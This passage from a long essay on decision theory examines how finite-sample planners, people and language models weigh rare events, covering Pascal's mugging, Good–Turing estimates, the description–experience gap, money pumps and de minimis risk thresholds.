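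The agent would need about 3 million plays without a win to show with 95% confidence that the gamble is worth less than the sure 1. The number of plays needed grows in proportion to the prize. For Bostrom's offer of 10^18 days, it is 3 × 10^18, which would take about 95 years to simulate at a billion samples per second. If Pascal's simulator matched his stated odds, about 300 of those samples would be wins.

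The upper bound isn't an estimate, so the agent shouldn't value the gamble at 30,000 either. To estimate the value, it also needs a view of the odds before it starts. Suppose it thinks the gamble either never pays or pays 1 time in 1,000, with both equally likely. The gamble is then worth 500. A hundred plays without a win are certain in the first case and 90.5% likely in the second, so they lower the probability of the second case only from 50% to 47.5%, and the gamble is still worth 475. After 10,000 plays without a win, it would be worth about 0.05, and the agent could reasonably take the sure 1.

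These calculations assume that the agent watches real plays. If it draws from its own simulator instead, it learns nothing beyond what it already believes, and it will never see a possibility that the simulator leaves out.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

The 3/n bound applies to an event that the agent has thought of. For events it hasn't thought of, it can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen outcomes is

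(number of outcomes seen exactly once) / n

This works because, if one draw is set aside, its outcome is missing from the other n − 1 draws exactly when it occurred only once in the full sample. The share of such draws therefore estimates how often a further draw would produce something new. If a driver records what went wrong on 100 trips, and five problems each occurred once, the next trip has a roughly 5% chance of bringing a problem not yet on the list.

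The estimate doesn't show how bad that problem would be. If each unseen problem lowers the utility of a trip by 1, together they reduce its expected utility by 0.05. If each lowers it by 1,000,000, they reduce it by 50,000. The driver's records would be the same in both cases, because they include only problems that have already happened. The driver can bound the possible loss only with information from another source about how bad a trip can be.

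The Good–Turing estimate can also be too low when the sample misses a rare, large payoff. In 100 plays without a win, the outcome "nothing" occurs 100 times and no outcome occurs exactly once, so the estimated probability of an unseen outcome is zero. The true probability is 0.001. The difference is small, but it leaves out 1,000 in expected utility.

Finally, the estimate depends on how finely the agent divides outcomes. If the driver records each trip's duration to the millisecond, every duration will probably be unique, and the estimate will be 100%. This is correct, since the next duration will almost certainly be new too, but it doesn't help the driver decide whether to drive.

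### People who sample and people who read

People also treat rare events differently depending on whether they sample them or read about them. Parents who looked up a childhood vaccine on a US government website in the early 2000s would have read that about 1 child in 14,000 has seizures afterwards. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen this.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared the two ways of learning in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities, and the other half clicked buttons to sample the gambles, as in Hertwig and Pleskac's study. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 students in each group answered each problem.

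| Riskier option | Alternative | Chose riskier option after reading | Chose riskier option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | Sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | Sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

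The differences averaged 36 percentage points, and all but the one in the second row were statistically significant. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare event less weight than the readers did. (In the first and fourth rows, the rare event is the 20% chance of getting or losing nothing.) Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

People are usually said to underweight rare outcomes after sampling and overweight them after reading the odds. The overweighting is a standard finding from earlier research on stated odds, but it isn't equally clear in every row. For instance, only 48% of readers chose a 10% chance of 32 over a sure 3, although the gamble has a slightly higher expected value.

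Small samples explain much of the difference in this experiment. The median student drew 15 outcomes in total, and 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. In the choice between a 10% chance of 32 and a sure 3, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. One of the 19 students who saw it less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with four of the other six. Later draws also predicted students' choices better than earlier draws did (75% against 59%), which reduces the effective sample further.

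The gap is usually smaller than in this first study. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and much smaller when both were risky, perhaps because both options then contained rare events whose effects partly cancelled out. With a safe option, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer.

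Wulff and colleagues identify small samples as the largest cause of the gap, but don't quantify its share. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Some of the gap remains without sampling error, and Wulff and colleagues don't settle what causes it. Studies that reduced or removed the error still found an average gap of 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. The gap also persisted in 3,681 trials that Wulff and colleagues selected because people had seen outcomes at close to their true frequencies.

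One result suggests that people who sample behave much like a finite-sample planner. When people had missed at least one outcome, they chose the option with the higher sample average a median of 89% of the time, compared with 66% when they had seen every outcome. People who had missed an outcome therefore seldom allowed for what they hadn't seen, although the 89% may partly reflect easier choices, such as one between an option that had produced only zeros and a sure 3. Among people who read the odds, only 55% of choices maximised expected value.

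Naming an outcome may be enough to make people consider it again. In a 2011 experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, included in Wulff and colleagues' review, participants saw a list of all possible outcomes after they finished sampling. They then overweighted rare outcomes, though less than people who had read the probabilities.

These findings suggest that people would give a mugger's story more weight than they would if they relied on their own samples. But the rarest event in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment had a probability of 2.5%, far higher than 1 in 10 quadrillion. Most people who read about the mugging still think Pascal should keep his wallet. They have been told the claim and the odds, so a failure to sample can't fully explain their answer.

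### Language models with odds and histories

Language models can receive either the odds or a list of past outcomes as text, so researchers have tested them for a similar gap. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices with either stated probabilities or a history of 20 or 100 payoffs. Unlike the students who clicked buttons, the models didn't decide how much to sample. They could in principle count the payoffs and calculate an average.

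In Ge and colleagues' study, the leading models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose much as an agent that maximises expected payoff would, and switching from stated odds to histories made only a modest difference. Conversational models moved much further from maximising when they saw histories, as did most of the smaller, openly available reasoning models. People moved slightly closer to maximising. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and a history of 100 payoffs will usually omit anything much rarer than 1 in 100, so the results don't show how these models would respond to Pascal's mugger.

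An older experiment shows that a model can be given evidence of a rare event and still neglect it. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, choose between the same two options 100 times. After each choice, the models saw what both options had paid. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky one paid 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lost 10, an average loss of 0.1 per trial. The models took the risky option in 74% to 90% of trials, depending on the model and how it received the history, compared with 71% for people.

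The models reached this result differently from people. Right after a loss of 10, they usually avoided the risky option, but by the next trial they had largely returned to it. Across four tasks, 78% to 91% of their choices matched a rule that picks whichever option paid more last time, compared with 67% for people. In one version of the experiment, each prompt listed all earlier results, yet the models acted much like planners with a single sample, so being able to read about a rare event doesn't guarantee that an agent will weigh it correctly.

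### Reasons to refuse, or to pay

An agent that multiplies the probability by the payoff needs some other reason to refuse the mugger. It could ignore the result and follow its samples, but it would then be choosing to discount small probabilities and would have to defend that choice like any other explicit rule.

An agent that adopts a fixed threshold has to explain why probabilities below it don't matter. Hájek and Jackson describe a case from the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek that makes such a threshold harder to justify. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and she offers to release it if it snows in Los Angeles next week, in exchange for a wallet. The chance is tiny, but paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger. If so, a sensible long shot differs from a mugging in more than its probability, and lowering the threshold won't necessarily sort the cases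 correctly.

A bounded utility function would also let Pascal refuse. At his stated odds, any ceiling below 10^16 happy days makes the offer worth less than his wallet. That is about 27 trillion years of happiness, so a ceiling just below it would hardly affect his ordinary decisions. But he would have to believe that happiness beyond the ceiling adds nothing, not just pick a ceiling that defeats this mugger.

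Pascal could instead give less credence to larger promises, as he does at first in Bostrom's dialogue. He allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of 2,000 times as much. His mistake may be that he later names a single probability for promises of any size. Baumann (2009) objects that the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has named that probability.

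For this defence to work against every promise, the probability has to fall at least as fast as the reward grows. Suppose Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a promise of 1,000 days. If the probability falls in proportion to the number of days promised, every larger promise has an expected value of one day. If it falls only in proportion to the square root of that number, a promise of 10^18 days has an expected value of about 32 million days. A general preference for simple hypotheses doesn't make the probability fall fast enough, because a short phrase can name an enormous number.

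The LessWrong wiki describes a justification for a steeper fall, suggested by the economist Robin Hanson. If one person controls the fate of N others who have no similar power in return, only about one person in N can be in that position. Anyone told that they are in it should therefore divide the claim's probability by about N. This argument applies to Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens a vast number of people, but not obviously to Bostrom's, who offers all the extra days to Pascal himself.

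The remaining option is to accept the calculation and pay. Hájek and Jackson note that some philosophers defend fanaticism because they find the alternatives worse, and conclude that the question is still open. But an agent willing to pay must still calculate correctly, which may be impossible. According to the LessWrong wiki, Peter de Blanc proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's expected utilities are undefined if it gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and its utilities grow without limit.

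Even with only two hypotheses, the calculation can be too sensitive to small differences in probability to trust. Suppose Pascal also considers a being who would give him 10^18 days for refusing. The two cancel out if they are equally likely, as with the tempter described earlier. But if the mugger's story is more than 1% likelier than the alternative, he should pay. If both rewards were a trillion times larger, a difference of one part in 100 trillion would be enough. Pascal would have to compare two wild guesses that precisely, and no realistic number of samples could help him.

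## Is a risk attitude set by the computing budget arbitrary?

Giving a finite-sample planner more time can change its attitude to risk, even if its beliefs and values stay the same. Suppose it draws 1,000 samples a second and faces the running example, a choice between a sure 1 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000,000. It gambles in 9.5% of runs with a deadline of a tenth of a second, in 63% with one second, and almost always with ten seconds.

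If the 1,000,000 is a loss that comes with an otherwise safe gain of 1, the same percentages show how often the planner refuses the risk. More time therefore makes it safer against rare harms. It also makes the planner easier prey for anyone with an improbable promise, such as a mugger whose story has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true:

| Sample budget n | Avoids a 1 in 1,000 catastrophe | Pays the mugger |
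|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

A budget of 3,000 looks like a good compromise only because the mugger's story is a hundred times less probable than the catastrophe. With that budget, the planner would avoid the catastrophe in 95% of runs and pay the mugger in only 3%. If the story and the catastrophe were equally probable, the planner would pay the mugger exactly as often as it avoided the catastrophe, whatever its budget.

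A critic can object that a deadline has nothing to do with how likely or how bad a catastrophe is. Explicit thresholds face a similar complaint. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) quotes the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asks why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not a risk of 1.00001 in a million. The planner avoids this problem because it has no sharp cutoff. With the 693,000 samples that put its threshold at 1 in a million, the chance that the catastrophe appears in at least one sample differs by less than 0.001 percentage points between the two risks. But the lack of a sharp cutoff doesn't justify a threshold of 1 in a million when a slower computer would have put it at 1 in 145.

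One reply is that planners with different budgets differ in accuracy, not in their attitudes to risk. The planner with more samples usually estimates the true expected utilities more closely. This reply removes the arbitrariness, but it also implies that the planner's refusal to pay the mugger is a mistake. Anyone who thinks the refusal shows good judgement has to defend the budget that produced it.

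### One step or the whole plan

The length of each sample also affects which risks the planner ignores, as with the self-driving car that could simulate single manoeuvres or whole driving careers. Suppose a robot can take up to 1,000 steps. Each step is worth 1 but has a 0.1% chance of an accident worth −1,000,000. If the robot simulates a single step 100 times, it misses the accident 90% of the time. If it simulates all 1,000 steps once, it sees at least one accident 63% of the time.

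The longer simulation takes ten times as much computing, but that isn't the main reason for the difference. A robot that decides before every step, with 100 samples each time, simulates 100,000 steps in total. About 100 of these contain an accident, but the robot discards each batch of samples before it draws the next. It therefore goes ahead about 905 times out of 1,000 and has a 60% chance of an accident. If it used the same 100,000 simulated steps for 100 runs of the whole journey, about 63 runs would contain an accident, and it would stay where it was.

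Simulating whole plans makes a rare event easier to see if it only has to happen once, but harder to see if several have to happen in a row. Kosonen describes a series of bets called Discounter's Ruin, each with a 1% chance of winning:

- The first bet wins $10 and otherwise loses a cent.
- The second wins $10,000 and otherwise loses $10.
- The third wins $10 million and otherwise loses $10,000.

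The agent gets each offer only if it wins the previous bet. A discounter with a threshold just below 1% accepts every bet if it considers them one at a time. It then pursues a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, which it would ignore if it considered the series as a whole. A planner with 100 samples that values dollars at face value accepts each bet in 63% of runs if it simulates the bets separately, but refuses in at least 99% of runs if it simulates the whole series.

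Kosonen notes that Nicholas Smith and Monton answer a related objection by saying that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. That would help the robot, but it is less clear what to do when other agents make some of the choices. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many separate defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it.

Suppose 5,000 missile systems each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If they all fire, the chance of stopping it is 99.3%. But if every operator is a discounter who ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance, nobody fires. Planners with 100 samples do somewhat better because their choices are partly random. If each considers only its own missile, about 476 sample a hit and fire, which gives a 38% chance of stopping the asteroid. With 1,000 samples each, the chance rises to 96%. If each operator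 instead simulated what would happen if everyone fired, even a single sample would usually lead it to fire.

An operator who reasons as part of the group fires when there are 4,999 others but typically doesn't when it is alone. Yet in terms of expected utility, the lone operator has the stronger reason to fire, because a missile is far more likely to make the difference if it is the only one. Kosonen also counts it against discounting that the choices facing distant strangers can affect what an agent should do, even if the agent can't influence them.

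### Paying to prevent a later choice

A money pump is a series of trades that can lead some agents to pay for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that one such pump undermines the plausibility of discounting small probabilities. That pump exploits violations of Independence, and the planner's typical choices also violate Independence.

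Suppose a planner with 100 samples holds a ticket with a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 1. If it wins, it can swap the prize for a 10% chance of 1,000,000. Before the draw, it can pay 0.005 to rule out the swap.

The planner can predict that it would almost certainly swap if it won, because a 10% chance nearly always shows up in 100 samples. Unless it pays, it effectively has a 0.5% chance of 1,000,000, which is absent from its samples in 61% of runs. Paying preserves its 5% chance of a prize worth 1, which nearly always appears in its samples. It therefore pays in about 60% of runs, although it could keep the ticket for free and decline the swap later. An expected-utility maximiser would not pay, and would take the swap if it won.

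A planner with 1,000 samples would almost never pay in this case. But if the ticket's chance of winning and the fee were both ten times smaller, it too would pay in about 60% of runs. More computing protects a planner from a particular money pump, but not from all of them. An exploiter still has to know roughly how many samples the planner draws.

The planner could avoid paying by committing in advance to decline the swap. Kosonen objects that a discounter who keeps such commitments will sometimes have to accept a terrible gamble. In one of her examples, the agent sticks to a plan that gives it a 49% chance of a very bad outcome and a trivial gain otherwise, even though it could have guaranteed that it would neither gain nor lose anything.

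Pruss (2023) raises a closely related objection, that an agent that neglects tiny probabilities can count a small chance of a terrible deal as a good deal. Suppose a deal has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. A planner with 100 samples almost always refuses it. But if the planner is offered a 5% chance of being bound by the deal, the probability of the loss is only 0.5%, and the planner accepts in 60% of runs. If the 5% chance comes up, the planner is bound by a deal it would almost always have refused if offered it directly. A planner with 1,000 samples makes the same mistake when offered a 0.5% chance of the deal. Pruss doubts that phasing out small probabilities gradually would solve this problem. The planner still has the problem, even though its chance of seeing an event falls gradually as the event becomes less likely.

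Gradual neglect does help with another of Kosonen's money pumps. A discounter will pay a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small increase in the probability of a prize if the increase takes the probability over the threshold. Suppose a planner with 100 samples can pay a small fee to raise its chance of winning 1,000,000 from 0.68% to 0.69%. It pays in about 31% of runs if it uses fresh draws for each option, and in about 1% if it compares the options on shared states. Kosonen considers this money pump less serious because the agent gets a slightly better chance for its money.

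Money pumps also threaten agents that don't discount. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes an agent with unbounded utility that holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with slightly better prizes than usual. Once it knows what it has won, it will pay 100 to swap the prize for a new play of the ordinary game, because any prize is finite and the new play has infinite expected utility. It foresees this and pays 50 beforehand to prevent the swap. A planner with 1,000 samples typically values a new play at about 12.5, so it wouldn't pay 100 for one and has no reason to pay the 50. Both the planner and an unbounded expected-utility maximiser can therefore be exploited, and each can resist some schemes that work on the other.

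### Towns and countries

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that any acceptable de minimis threshold must depend on context. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person might seem negligible in a group of 100 people, but not in a population of billions. Regulators therefore have to decide how large a group to consider, and Lundgren and Stefánsson think both options fail. If regulators apply the threshold to small groups separately, they can end up ignoring the near-certain death of someone in the population. If they apply it to the whole population over time, the analysis is too difficult for agents with limited knowledge and reasoning ability.

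A finite-sample planner's decision can depend on whether it plans for one town or for the whole country. Suppose a chemical kills each exposed person with a probability of 1 in a million, and a country has 10,000 towns of 1,000 people. In each town, the chance of at least one death is about 1 in 1,000. If every town council uses a planner with 100 samples, about 9,050 councils find no deaths in their samples and approve the chemical, and about nine people in those towns die. For a planner covering the whole country, a typical sample would include about ten deaths, so even a single sample would almost always include some.

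Sampling removes part of the difficulty that Lundgren and Stefánsson see in the national analysis. They point out that a regulator would have to consider the chemical's long-term effects, including how it might combine with other chemicals that later regulators approve. A planner doesn't have to list all the combinations, because one simulated future can contain every chemical at once. But its simulator still has to give the right probabilities to decisions that nobody has made yet, and drawing more samples doesn't correct wrong probabilities.

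The risk researchers Aven and Seif defend de minimis rules as useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* and restate the dilemma. A practical rule can be useful without being correct in every case, but its users still have to choose the size of the group. A planner's budget doesn't determine that size either, since a planner with the same 100 samples can approve the chemical town by town and reject it for the country.

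Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to rules that ignore small risks completely. They imagine two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good, even though choosing the safe one has no downside. A planner that breaks ties by flipping a coin would choose the dangerous paint almost half of the time, just as it often turned down the free lottery ticket.

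### Can the evidence set the threshold?

Some defenders of discounting think the quality of the agent's evidence can provide a threshold that isn't arbitrary. Monton argues that people can't form precise, well-considered probabilities for the immense range of remote possibilities, so they should ignore them. On this view, an agent's evidence can distinguish probabilities only down to a certain size. For example, a motorcyclist with records of 1,000 rides can't tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a risk of 1 in a million, and may treat both as zero.

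This would justify a planner's threshold only if its sample budget matched its evidence. The two could match if the planner replayed 1,000 recorded rides instead of simulating new ones. Its threshold of about 1 in 1,400 would then be close to the smallest risk the records were likely to reveal. But if hardware or a deadline determines the number of samples, there is no reason to expect a match. A planner that has records of a million rides but draws only 100 samples leaves most of its evidence unused. With 100 records and a million samples, it calculates the consequences of its model far more precisely than the evidence supports. In the running example, the planner has the exact odds, so a lack of evidence can't justify missing the prize.

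Even when the evidence is poor, it isn't obvious that the agent should round down. Suppose the operator of an asteroid defence system knows only that its chance of success is between 0 and 1 in 900 million. The evidence is compatible with both ends of that range. If a missile costs little compared with the loss of humanity, it seems wiser to assume the higher value. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention a view on which an agent that dislikes risk should be more cautious when it is less sure of the probabilities. That view would lower the threshold when evidence is weak, whereas the defence from resolution raises it.

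The defence is more convincing when remote possibilities favour opposite actions and are hard to compare, as with the honest mugger and the tempter. Ignoring both may then be the best an agent can do. But a finite-sample planner ignores rare events whether or not anything offsets them.

The resolution of evidence can also depend on facts unrelated to how serious a risk is. Lundgren and Stefánsson cite an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which exposure to any of several substances adds 0.5 percentage points to a person's chance of death. If almost nobody would otherwise die of the same cause, researchers can identify the victims. If 10% would die of it anyway, researchers can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation. The added risk is the same in both cases, so the example counts against ignoring a risk just because it is undetectable.

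A planner can have the same difficulty. Suppose it must choose between exposure and no exposure, all else being equal, using 100 fresh draws for each option. It chooses correctly in about 70% of runs if the background risk is near zero, but in only about 55% if that risk is 10%. If it compares the options on shared states, it chooses correctly in about 70% of runs in both cases, because the background deaths occur under both options and cancel out.

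### Can costs and stakes set the budget?

Some psychologists, including Lieder and colleagues, think some apparent biases come from a rational use of limited mental resources. On their view, a budget isn't arbitrary if it balances the resources used to draw more samples against the benefit of choosing better, as the optimal budgets calculated earlier do. Two agents with the same beliefs and values can reasonably draw different numbers of samples because sampling takes more resources for one than for the other.

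When the computing budget sets an agent's risk attitude, the agent's exposure to danger depends on the price of computing. Suppose an agent can accept an option with a benefit of 1 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000, and it accepts unless the loss appears in its samples. The table shows how many samples it should draw at different costs per sample.

| Cost per sample | Best budget | Chance of noticing the danger |
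|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 2,197 | 89% |
| 0.0001 | 4,498 | 99% |

A limited computing budget can justify an agent's decision to stop sampling, but not a choice made as if there were no dangers left to find. A defender of letting the budget set the risk attitude could reply that people also inspect a used car more carefully when the inspection is cheap. But a buyer who can't afford an inspection may still refuse the car because similar cars often have faults. Likewise, an agent that draws no samples could refuse an option if it knows that such options are often dangerous.

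The defence also requires that a designer, experience or evolution has adjusted the budget to the stakes and to the resources that sampling uses. If a planner draws 100 samples because that is all its hardware can manage in a tenth of a second, it draws 100 both to choose a film and to decide whether to shut down a reactor. The number might be about right for one of these decisions, but only by luck. A deadline can justify a limit on sampling, since a car that is about to hit an obstacle has to act on the samples it has. But it doesn't justify the same limit when the car is parked and could work out a policy for emergencies in advance.

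The obvious improvement is to make the number of samples depend on the stakes. Suppose the planner compares a sure amount c with a rare gain or loss of size V. The rare outcome should change its choice when pV is greater than c. If the planner draws

n = 3V/c

samples, then np is greater than 3 for every such outcome, so the planner sees it in at least 95% of runs. In the running example, this means drawing 3 million samples, and the planner takes the gamble practically every time. A motorcyclist who stands to lose a billion for a benefit of 1 would need 3 billion samples, but would then notice the danger. The planner's threshold now falls as the stakes rise, and it no longer depends on the hardware, provided that the hardware can draw that many samples.

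But the same rule removes the planner's protection against muggers. When a mugger makes Bostrom's offer of 10^18 happy days, the planner draws so many samples that the mugger almost certainly delivers in at least one of them, so the planner pays. This makes it reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

If the budget grows more slowly, the mugger only has to promise more. Suppose n is the square root of V. The planner then draws a billion samples for Bostrom's offer and has about a 1 in 10 million chance of a hit. But if the mugger offers 10^32 days and his story remains equally likely, the planner draws 10^16 samples and pays in 63% of runs. This works against any budget that grows without limit as the stakes rise, because for any fixed probability above zero, some promise is large enough to make a hit almost certain.

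A designer could stop this by setting a maximum budget. At very high stakes, the planner would then again have a fixed threshold and preferences that can be cyclic, and the designer would have to justify the maximum. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* describes a similar choice for explicit discounters, between fanatical verdicts and cyclic preferences.

As with the optimal budgets, the planner has to know V before it starts sampling. If it doesn't know about a possible disaster, it sets its budget by the smaller stakes it knows about. And if it relies on other people's reports of the stakes, they can control how much it samples.
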